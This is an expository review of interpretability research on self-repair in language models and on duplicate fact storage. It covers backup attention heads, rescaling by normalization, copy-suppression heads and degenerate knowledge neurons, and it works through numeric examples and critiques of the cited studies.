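| B (backup) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N (bystander) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (always needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

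In the intact model, B and N look the same because both are active, ablating either has no effect, and both have zero gradient. Gong and colleagues use a model like this one, but without C, to prove that no score built from those three measurements can tell a fully dormant backup from a bystander. Measuring effects only after P is removed would separate B from N but rank C as high as B. Subtracting the effects measured in the intact model leaves B alone at the top.

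Step 3 removes the whole primary set at once because a backup may respond only when every name mover is missing. Testing each candidate with one name mover at a time would miss such a backup. These cases seem to matter little in GPT-2 Small, where a pairwise version of the method did nearly as well, but the joint version also needs less computation. It takes about 280 passes over the prompts for GPT-2 Small, which ran in less than six seconds on one graphics processor. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took about six minutes.

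### How well the method finds known backups

In their main test, Gong and colleagues checked whether the eight documented backups ranked near the top. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Among the standard scores that use only the intact model, the best was a gradient method, at 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, scored 0.758.

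The result depends on which heads the researchers remove. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. The 16 closest matches averaged only about 0.40.

The list is still fairly rough despite the high ROC-AUC. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups, because the original cutoff was arbitrary. Gong and colleagues built a second reference list from attention patterns and weights, without removing any part of the model, and it included two heads missing from the original eight.

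The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 also overstates how much worse intact-model methods perform. Checking which heads' activity rises and falls with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation. Measuring how strongly each head attends to the right name scored 0.96, although that requires knowing in advance what the backups should be doing. Some measurements of the intact model can therefore detect backups. The proof about dormant backups does not rule this out, because it covers only a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect.

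However, co-activity can't establish that a head takes part in the repair. To test that directly, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze selected heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

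They also added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured incompleteness using a single set K, the name movers, by comparing how much performance drops in the circuit and in the model when K is removed. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap between the two drops from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. (The main text also gives 0.75 and 0.21 for this test, but the abstract and the appendix agree on 0.47 and 0.24.) Choosing heads by their effect after removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though this ranking had been poor at finding the known backups. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

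### Other tasks and other models

Nobody has a list of known backups outside this one circuit, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much of the repair each head carried. They ablated four kinds of heads in GPT-2 Small, each on three prompt formats, and checked whether heads with more growth also carried more of the repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but weak, with a mean rank correlation of 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement. The direction of the relationship seems fairly dependable, but the score predicts little about how much any given head contributes.

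The last test covered eight other models, from 160 million to about 8 billion parameters. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In all eight models, ablating ten more heads chosen by the method did more damage than ablating ten random ones, between 1.9 and 22 times as much. But random heads are an easy baseline to beat. The method's heads did more damage than the next ten induction heads in only five of the eight models. The gradient method that had scored 0.665 on GPT-2 Small also did slightly better on average across model families (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70 for this method). The experiment shows that the selected heads matter to the task once the primary set is gone, but not that they were dormant before.

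None of these tasks involves a stored fact. The models either copy a name from the prompt or continue a repeated string of random tokens, so the answer is already in the prompt. Gong and colleagues also applied the calculation to groups of MLP neurons, the kind of component that loads facts, but only to check that it runs, and they did not test it on factual questions.

The method could be applied to a fact by using the MLP layers that load "German" at the "Merkel" token as the primary set. If the model still answered "German" without them, components with high growth might hold a second copy of the fact or lie on the path leading out of one. They would need a further check because the score counts any change in the predicted words, so a component that starts supplying a plausible guess, such as "English", could rank as high as one that supplies "German".

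A search for backups can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) located circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things, in four models. The researchers deleted each circuit's connections and ran the same automated search on what was left, but the best replacement circuits recovered almost none of the behavior. They caution that a backup might be too spread out for their search to find, or might appear only with different prompts. The result also doesn't rule out a backup that shares the original circuit's early stages, because deleting the whole circuit would have disabled that backup too. The backup name movers are of this kind, since they depend on earlier heads to determine which name to copy.

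## Causes of self-repair that need no second copy

Some of the repair in GPT-2 Small came from heads that lowered the right name's score less than before. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for causes of self-repair on ordinary text, where nobody had mapped a circuit. They traced some of it to the rescaling step at the end of the model, which stores no facts, and some to a few MLP neurons that normally lower the predicted word's score.

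### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda first tested Pythia-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of its training text. They ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the token that actually came next. They repeated this on other sizes of Pythia, on GPT-2 and on Llama-7B. A typical head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

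Rushing and Nanda illustrate their self-repair formula with a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, the result would be −0.2, because later components would be doing worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

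Many heads in the later layers showed repair, across model families and sizes, so the effect isn't limited to factual prompts or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was incomplete, since the right token's logit still fell on average, and it was very noisy. The researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, the size of the direct effect was a poor predictor of how far the logit would fall, even though one of them often had a large direct effect.

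Rushing and Nanda had hoped that single heads would give cleaner results than whole layers, but they didn't. The very regular response that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 may be partly due to their prompts, which were all short factual statements of similar form.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP layer could take over their function. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so even the last MLP layer doesn't receive the output of the last heads. That leaves only the normalization of the final vector.

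### Repair by rescaling

Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream vector by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. GPT-2 and Pythia do this with LayerNorm, and Llama uses the simpler RMSNorm. If ablating a head makes the vector shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the other components' contributions to the logits.

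An invented model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows the size this can reach. The stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the logit of "German" is 10 times the first number divided by the length, or 6. A head that wrote 0.5 to the first number has a direct effect of 10 × 0.5 / 5 = 1. Without it, the logit should fall to 5. What actually happens depends on what else the head wrote:

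| Output of the head | Stream after zero ablation | Length | Logit of "German" | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (2.5, 4) | 4.72 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | 4.30 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 3) | 3.91 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the logit for "German" is higher without the head than with it, even though the head's direct effect was to raise that logit and the other components' outputs are unchanged. Removing a head that wrote (0.5, −1) would instead lengthen the stream to 5.59 and lower the logit to about 4.5, a larger drop than the head's direct effect.

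Rushing and Nanda derive a general formula, in which S is the scale in the intact model and S′ the scale after the ablation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For the first row, S/S′ is 5/4.72 = 1.06. The first term is 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 and the second is 1.06 × (−1) = −1.06, for a total of −0.7. The first term is the repair, and it grows with the original logit. That logit is usually much larger than any one head's contribution, so a ratio only slightly above 1 can matter. If the right word leads another by 10 logits, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to its lead.

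Real ablations tend to shorten the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest this happens because components often write in similar directions, especially when many of them promote the same word. Removing one then shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text doesn't restore the lost length. They measured this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On the tokens where this head mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, as in the last row of the table.

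Across many layers and models, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as evidence that the mechanism is real and not negligible, but not as a precise measurement. For each token, they divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0% and 100%, then averaged across tokens. Without the caps, a few extreme tokens made the average meaningless. With them, an average of 30% could also arise if rescaling outweighed the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others. The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, not of the repair, so if later changes restored 60% of the direct effect, rescaling would account for half of the repair.

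Rescaling also can't return an answer to first place after an ablation, because it multiplies all the logits by practically the same factor and so keeps their order. Suppose an ablation leaves "German" at 4 and "English" at 5. Rescaling by a ratio of 1.06 raises them to 4.24 and 5.3. The increase of 0.24 for "German" counts as self-repair, but the model still answers "English".

Rescaling by normalization doesn't explain the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization during their search, the ROC-AUC for detecting the known backups in GPT-2 Small rose from 0.941 to 0.983. If rescaling had made these heads look like backups, freezing it should have made them harder to detect. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes in three opposing neurons, one from each of three models. However, they replaced a signal with the one for the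 opposite answer instead of deleting it. Replacement can lengthen the residual stream vector, and they warn that their low figure doesn't carry over to deletion.

### Neurons that stop opposing the answer

The late MLP layers in the DeepMind model lowered the leading word's score, but lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this weaker lowering anti-erasure and looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and picked the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct word's score, and it did so less after the ablation.

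Yet the layer as a whole usually raised the correct word's score. A layer's total effect can therefore be positive before the ablation and more positive after it, as a substitute's would be, even when much of the change comes from neurons that had been lowering that score. This is a reason for caution when inferring substitution from layer totals.

A few neurons can account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one late head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The changes in the top few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair, but many other neurons also changed. Roughly 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly reacted, while the other 40% changed slightly, some up and some down, and largely canceled out. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had typically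 been opposing the right word beforehand, so erasure doesn't explain everything that happens in these layers.

The neurons that contribute most to self-repair also differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect a link to suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the scores of groups of related words. If so, the neurons that lower the score of "baseball" would mostly be different from those that lower the score of "German".

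The experiments by Ahmad and colleagues can test whether such a neuron has its own information about the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues reduced the signal from the neurons that carried most of a true-or-false verdict to zero, then reversed it so that it favored the wrong verdict. The fixed part of their formula is what a later unit still contributes when the signal favors neither answer. A neuron with its own evidence for the right verdict should support that verdict at that point.

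In the featured opposing neurons, one from each of the four models, the fixed part was negative. Each neuron began to support the right verdict only after the signal had turned well toward the wrong one. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 at the strongest reversal. A neuron that opposes whichever verdict is ahead would behave this way even if it carried no evidence of its own.

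A few units in Mistral-7B behave differently. One component of an attention head contributed about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and, by the fitted line, would contribute about 0.30 with the signal at neutral, so it must get some of its information from elsewhere in the model. It still follows the same linear rule, so a linear response doesn't by itself rule out that a unit helps produce the answer.

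### Copy-suppression heads

Attention heads can also erase. In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues worked out what one such head does in GPT-2 Small. The head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which helps the model predict "war".

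The head's weights fit this description closely. For 96% of the words in the vocabulary, a prediction of the word matched an earlier occurrence of the same word better than an occurrence of any other. For 85%, attending to the word put it among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. Removing everything from the head except this behavior preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

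L10H7's suppression leads almost automatically to self-repair. If an ablation removes the components that were predicting "love", L10H7 has nothing to suppress, so the logit for "love" falls by less than those components had added. In the indirect-object task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair that followed ablation of the three name movers.

Backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways. While the name movers predict "Mary", the backup heads attend to "Mary" less than they otherwise would, and the copy-suppression heads attend to it more. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, whereas the copy-suppression heads attend to it less and stop lowering its score. Both changes raise the score of "Mary", but only a backup head could promote the name if no other component did.

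This difference bears on the claim by Ahmad and colleagues that apparent self-repair is existing opposition growing weaker. They ran their gradual test on the indirect-object circuit and could fit a reliable line to seven of the ten heads within reach. All seven contributed more as the signal weakened. They may well be right that no head has to detect a failure and switch on. But a head that the name movers hold back and a head that suppresses their output would both produce such a line, and the first can copy "Mary" by itself. Showing that the response existed before the ablation therefore doesn't establish whether the head could supply the answer.

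Suppression also has backups. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, the second negative head, in the next layer, has less left to suppress. Ablating L10H7 often makes the second head suppress more. The model does have spare capacity here, but for lowering an answer's score.

### Neighboring layers that reverse each other

Neighboring layers oppose each other in five of seven model families, so erasure isn't confined to a few specialized neurons and heads. Patrawala and colleagues found that the similarities between neighboring layers form two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so on any given token some layers correct their predecessor and others don't.

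In OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, the pattern was missing after 5% of pretraining and visible in the middle layers after 21%. The layers cancel only some of what their predecessors write. The researchers took the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly and calculated how a layer would respond to a small change along each one. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and around +0.5, which reinforces it.

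These two numbers have very different consequences for an ablation. Suppose a layer writes 1 unit along a direction that favors "German":

| Response of the next layer | Net effect in the intact model | Direct effect lost | Total effect lost | Measured self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The measure indicates complete repair in the top row, although the first layer had made no net difference to the answer. In the bottom row it indicates breakage. If the balance between corrected and reinforced directions shifts from one token to the next, that could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found, though nobody has tested this.

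Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write several possible features and that the next layer, with more context, erases the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase the first two. They say they have not tested this idea. If it is correct, the erased material is mostly wrong guesses, so the idea would be a poor explanation for cases in which late layers suppress the right answer.

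GPT-2 has backup heads and copy-suppression heads but shows no correction between adjacent layers, so self-repair can't depend on that correction. In the five model families that do show it, layers further apart are mostly unrelated or reinforce each other, so the response of attention layer 20 to the loss of attention layer 18 in the DeepMind model would need another explanation.

### Why self-repair exists at all

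A model in normal use never loses a head or a layer, so protection against such a loss looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training might produce such protection anyway.

The DeepMind model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, the obvious candidate cause. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Adjacent layers do not oppose each other in GPT-2 and Phi, the families that Patrawala and colleagues identify as using dropout, which is the reverse of what we would expect if dropout caused that opposition. Dropout may still strengthen some kinds of backup.

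McGrath and colleagues propose a variant they call natural dropout. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, and that a network able to tolerate this would do better in the steps that followed. No study described here has looked for such breakages in a model's training history. The uneven distribution of backups also gives the idea little support. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the heads that detect the repeated name does far more damage than ablating the name movers. If backups arose because of accidents during training, one would expect them to protect the heads whose failure does the most damage, unless those heads rarely fail.

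According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough prediction of the next token, which each layer refines. Several heads in different layers can do the same job. Normally the earliest of these heads does it and leaves a signal that later heads can read. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead.

Rushing and Nanda report some support for this. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to the head's own input, as if its work had already been done. The head's direct effect shrank, and it shrank further when they added three or five times as much. The backup name movers also move names in ordinary text when the main name movers are intact, so they do more than compensate for missing name movers. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying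 names. This last test is drastic because it amounts to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents the correct name from the signal reaching the later heads, and most backup heads behaved almost as before. They must be reacting to something else in the name movers' output. It could be a sign that the task is already done, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

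A good deal of evidence counts against the iterative inference hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda found other heads whose effect grew when the heads read their own output. They also observed, though only informally, that induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. Perhaps these jobs are so basic that the same heads always do them. S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, are another difficulty because they work only as part of a chain of earlier and later heads, which a model can't easily repeat in every layer. Iterative inference may therefore describe the last step of a computation, where many heads can write the answer, much better than the earlier steps.

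The remaining explanation is that much self-repair has no purpose. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but changed their minds about part of the effect when they found that rescaling contributed to it. An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and its behavior there may reveal little about what training selected for. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalization fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

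Unnatural states can't fully explain self-repair, because the opposition is also present in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines only within the range of values that the neurons take on real text. They also found the same strong opposing neurons in the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning. Such opposition could be useful for reasons unrelated to damage. One theory in *Copy Suppression* is that it guards against overconfidence. Raising the probability of a word from 98% to 99% reduces a model's loss very little when the word is right and increases it more when the word is wrong. A component that restrains confident predictions would then improve the model in normal use, and would also restrain them less whenever an ablation made them less confident.

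This by-product explanation seems the most convincing one for rescaling and erasure. It is less convincing for backup heads, which can write the answer themselves, and iterative inference explains them better.

### Which mechanisms imply spare capacity

Only some of these mechanisms involve a component that could produce the answer if the ablated one were gone for good:

| Mechanism | Effect on the right answer before ablation | Change after ablation | Spare capacity to produce the answer? |
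|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Depends on the other components | Amplifies what they write | No |
| Erasing neurons | Negative | Less negative | No |
| Copy-suppression heads | Negative | Less negative | No |
| Correction by the next layer | Negative where it corrects | Disappears | No |
| Backup heads | Small or near zero | Positive | Yes |

The fourth row may have an exception. Patrawala and colleagues sometimes saw a boost after removing a layer's whole output, which would count as spare capacity if it also occurred for the answer to a question. Some units don't fit a single row. For example, one in Mistral-7B already supported the right verdict and supported it more after the signal weakened.

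Even the "yes" in the last row shows only that the model has a spare component that reads the stored fact, not that it stores a second copy, because none of these experiments disabled the weights that load the fact.

A low self-repair figure doesn't rule out a second copy either. Two stores could each add 4 to the logit of "German" through separate heads, regardless of what the other does. Disabling one store and its head would then lower the logit by exactly 4. Self-repair would be zero because no other component changes its output, but the second store may still be enough to give the right answer.

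## Switching off groups of neurons that hold the same fact

A researcher can show that a model stores a fact twice by disabling one store and finding that the model still answers correctly, then disabling both and finding that it no longer does. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, ran this kind of test on MLP neurons, which load facts according to the standard account. They concluded that different neurons can store the same fact, and called such neurons degenerate knowledge neurons. This is the most direct claim so far that language models store facts more than once.

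### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which argued that a handful of MLP neurons hold any given fact. To find them, researchers give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Tanzania is" and score each neuron by how much its activity raises the probability of "Dodoma". Let w be the neuron's normal value, w′ a baseline value that carries little information, and F(v) the probability of "Dodoma" when the neuron has the value v. The method, called integrated gradients, computes

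score = (w − w′) × average slope of F between w′ and w

The average slope matters because the slope at the normal value alone can be misleading. For example, if raising a neuron from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, and raising it further to its normal value of 4 changes nothing, the slope at 4 is zero. But the average slope from 0 to 4 is 0.15, so the score is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, the full rise in probability.

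Chen and colleagues take the baseline from a prompt with one word replaced by a placeholder. They repeat this for every word, add up each neuron's scores, and divide the sum by the total for its layer. Neurons whose resulting score is above a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that fact.

As the formula is written, this selection step can find only imperfect duplicates. A neuron's score equals F(w) − F(w′), the loss of probability when that neuron alone goes to its baseline, so a neuron with a perfect stand-in, like either input of the OR gate described earlier, scores zero and never becomes a candidate. Moving all of a layer's neurons together is quicker but wouldn't help if the stand-in is in another layer.

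### Suppressing neurons in pairs

Suppose ten neurons pass the threshold. In the paper's illustration, suppressing neurons 1 and 2 (group A) hardly lowers the probability of the answer, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5 (group B). Suppressing all five lowers it a lot, so A and B must hold the same fact. The formal definition has two conditions:

- suppressing any part of the set, but not all of it, lowers the probability by at most a small threshold, T_low
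- suppressing the whole set lowers it by more than a larger threshold, T_high

The word "degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. Chen and colleagues prefer it to "redundant" because each neuron may also help store other facts. Deleting one neuron might leave the model able to recall Dodoma but impair its recall of another fact.

Testing every subset of n neurons takes about 2^n runs, so the team assumed that each degenerate set has exactly two neurons, which reduces the number of runs to about n². Ten neurons have 45 pairs, compared with 1,023 subsets. The program first suppresses each neuron alone and discards any whose loss does visible damage, then tests the remaining neurons in pairs. It could not have found groups A and B in the illustration, which have five neurons between them. It would also miss a fact with three interchangeable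 neurons, since one of them stays active in every pairwise test.

Chen and colleagues found such pairs in multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks, and in multilingual GPT, which continues a text. A multilingual model might store each fact once per language, so they also searched the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2, and found pairs there too. Their editing experiments suggest that languages share only some of their storage. They compared editing the neurons that English and Chinese have in common with editing each language's neurons in turn, and scored each edit by how much it changed the target fact relative to an unrelated one. In multilingual BERT, editing the shared neurons worked better for Chinese facts (7.2 against 4.1), the result they emphasize, but worse for English facts (2.4 against 3.8).

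Another experiment casts doubt on whether the paired neurons hold individual facts. The team found pairs using some of the questions about a relation, such as capitals, and then used the average activity of those neurons to judge statements about other capitals. For English facts in multilingual BERT, this method scored 0.54 on F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.36 for asking the model directly. But neurons that help with capitals they were not selected for probably respond more to the relation than to a particular country such as Tanzania. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such neurons for 12 types of relation in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Switching off more of them harmed more facts, and the effect varied from fact to fact.

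### From pairs to groups of any size

In a follow-up on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, dropped the restriction to pairs. They still chose knowledge neurons by integrated gradients, but then sorted them into groups by the strength of their connections:

1. Set the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers to 1 divided by the size of the weight between them, so that strongly connected neurons are close. For neurons further apart, use the shortest chain through other knowledge neurons. Treat neurons in the same layer as infinitely far apart.
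2. Draw a circle around every neuron, enlarge all the circles together, and merge neurons into a cluster when their circles meet.
3. Measure how long each cluster lasts before it merges with something else. Keep the clusters that last more than half as long as the most durable one.
4. Activate each remaining cluster without the others, and keep it if the right answer has a probability of at least 0.3.

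For example, suppose neurons a and b merge at a radius of 1, c joins them at 2, and d joins at 6. The cluster {a, b} lasts for 1 unit and {a, b, c} lasts for 4, so step 3 keeps only {a, b, c}.

The team then suppressed the groups in every combination and measured the relative drop in the answer's probability. In the table, "some" is the average over all combinations that leave at least one group active.

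| Groups found for a fact | GPT-2, some suppressed | GPT-2, all suppressed | LLaMA2-7B, some suppressed | LLaMA2-7B, all suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 7.8% | 50.1% |
| 17 | none found | none found | 31.2% | 135% |
| Average | 9.3% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Earlier pairwise method | −0.8% | 0.9% | −1.0% | 2.0% |

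The GPT-2 average is what one would expect if the model stored a fact in several places. The model loses about a tenth of the answer's probability while at least one group remains, and more than half when all are switched off. The contrast is much weaker in LLaMA2-7B. K-means and hierarchical clustering, two standard clustering methods, produced larger average drops in that model under full suppression (39.2% and 44.0%), but also under partial suppression (20.1% and 27.5%).

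The last row counts against the 2023 result. Suppressing both neurons of a pair lowered the probability by only 0.9% in GPT-2, even though the pairwise method selects pairs that should cause significant damage when both are suppressed. Either the original T_high was very low, or the method doesn't transfer well to the new dataset. Single pairs don't look like complete stores of a fact in either case.

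The percentages need caution because the stated formula, (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before, can never exceed 100%, yet the table contains 135%. If the calculation divided by the probability after suppression instead, 55.6% would mean that 64% of the original probability remained in GPT-2, not 44%. The team also excluded facts with changes above 900%, on the grounds that the model had barely learned them.

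A revised version, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), replaces these averages with a score for how suddenly the answer gives way:

score = |final drop − mean of the partial drops| ÷ standard deviation of the partial drops

The method averaged 26.8 on this score in GPT-2, against 8.7 for the best alternative, and 11.6 against 10.5 in LLaMA2-7B. But a sharp final step scores highly however small it is. Partial drops of 1% and 1.2% followed by a final drop of 5% would score higher than every LLaMA2 result in the paper, even though the model's confidence in its answer would barely change. The formula doesn't work for facts with two groups, so the team used the difference between the two drops and included it in the same average as the ratios.

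### Whether the groups are separate copies

By the stated formula, suppressing every group left the answer with 44% of its original probability in GPT-2 and 71% in LLaMA2-7B. An answer that started at 0.6 would fall to about 0.26 in GPT-2 or 0.43 in LLaMA2-7B, and might still be the most probable answer. The remaining probability could come from other stores of the fact that the search missed, or the groups might only strengthen an answer that the rest of the model supplies.

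A sudden drop at the end doesn't settle which. Models compute probabilities from logits in a way that hides early losses, so a jump can appear even when the contributions simply add up. Take an invented case in which "Dodoma" leads its only rival by 6 logits, and groups A and B each contribute 4 of them:

| Suppressed | Lead of "Dodoma" | Probability of "Dodoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 99.8% |
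| A or B | 2 | 88% |
| A and B | −2 | 12% |

The relative drop goes from 12% to 88%, although each group's output is exactly the same whether or not the other is active. A and B might be two stores of the fact, or they might be two sets of late neurons that both amplify "Dodoma" after attention heads have brought it to the last token. In the second case, they share one source, and editing that source would stop both from amplifying "Dodoma".

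The neurons' position makes this second interpretation plausible. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, the degenerate neurons are concentrated in the middle and final layers, whereas Geva and colleagues traced the lookup of a subject's attributes mostly to early MLP layers. A direct test would be to disable early MLP layers at the subject's last token and check whether A and B both lose their activity. If one early layer feeds both, A and B only read the fact from a single store. Neither paper reports such a test.

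The grouping step also assumes that neurons in distant layers are connected only through chains of other knowledge neurons, which ignores their direct connection through the residual stream. Two groups that look far apart may therefore depend heavily on each other. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including that their distance measure ignores the sign of a weight. A neuron that strongly inhibits another therefore counts as close to it, just like one that excites it.

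The number of groups depends partly on the settings. For step 3, the team tried cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 of the longest-lasting cluster before choosing 0.5. If a fact had clusters lasting 4, 3, 2.2 and 1.5 units, and all of them passed step 4, a cutoff of 0.3 would give four groups, 0.5 would give three, and 0.7 would give two. For the probability in step 4, the team tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. The selection rules also allow groups to share neurons. A small cluster sits inside the larger one it grows into, and if both last long enough, they can both count. So a fact with 17 groups in LLaMA2-7B doesn't necessarily have close to 17 stores.

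The evidence that these neurons matter for learning is better. When the team trained the models on changed facts, weights changed substantially in about 80% of the degenerate neurons in GPT-2, compared with 61% of the other knowledge neurons and 3% of random ones. Training only the degenerate neurons taught LLaMA2-7B the new facts nearly as well as training all neurons did (68.2% accuracy against 69.2%) and preserved far more of the old ones (62.9% against 35.7%). The degenerate neurons are evidently a good place to write facts, but these results don't show that each group holds its own copy, since training changed neurons from many groups at the same time.

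### The critique of knowledge neurons

All this assumes that integrated gradients find neurons that store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by applying the same search to grammar. English allows "those horses" but not "that horses", and a model that follows this rule isn't recalling a fact about the world.

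The search worked just as well, finding one neuron in BERT with high scores for "this" and "that" and another with high scores for "these" and "those". Suppressing the second neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun but more often goes with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words occur together, and that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

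The number of knowledge neurons is usually so small because their search keeps only neurons that score highly on a large enough share of the prompts, and adjusts that share until two to five neurons remain. The search would therefore return only a few neurons even if a fact were spread over two hundred.

Suppressing the grammar neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the model's correct answers. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another team's finding that edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of attempts, depending on the model and dataset. They take this as evidence against the idea that the neurons store the fact.

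Taken alone, these failures don't count against duplicate storage, because we would also expect them if other copies supplied the answer. But the follow-up by Chen and colleagues weakens that defense, because suppressing every group they could find still left a large part of the answer's probability.

Niu and colleagues also examined the method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which edits the weights of an MLP layer. It almost always changed the answer to the edited prompt, but often changed nothing else. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed prompts about Canada's capital with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, the model's answer was a lawyer for people with a toothache but a dentist for people with "tooth pain".

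These failures make it harder to count copies of a fact. The link from Canada to Ottawa and the link from Ottawa to Canada might be two stores of one fact, or one store each of two associations. Either way, deleting the fact requires removing both links, but an experiment that groups neurons using only the prompt "The capital of Canada is" does not test for the link from Ottawa to Canada.

### The reply and later tests

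Chen and colleagues answered the critics briefly in 2025. They wrote that the critics also accept that analysis based on knowledge neurons often gives meaningful results, listed the criticism as a limitation of their work, and suggested combining their approach with newer theories. They offered no experiment to separate stored facts from word patterns.

One of the critical studies they cite, *Knowledge Localization* (2024), is by largely the same team. It found that many facts are not held by a fixed set of neurons, and it proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query. Accounting for this when erasing facts from LLaMA3-8B improved results by 8% and 9% over two baselines. If the neurons do depend on the query, two wordings of a question could turn up different sets of neurons for the same fact, and a search based on one wording could miss most of the fact's neurons.

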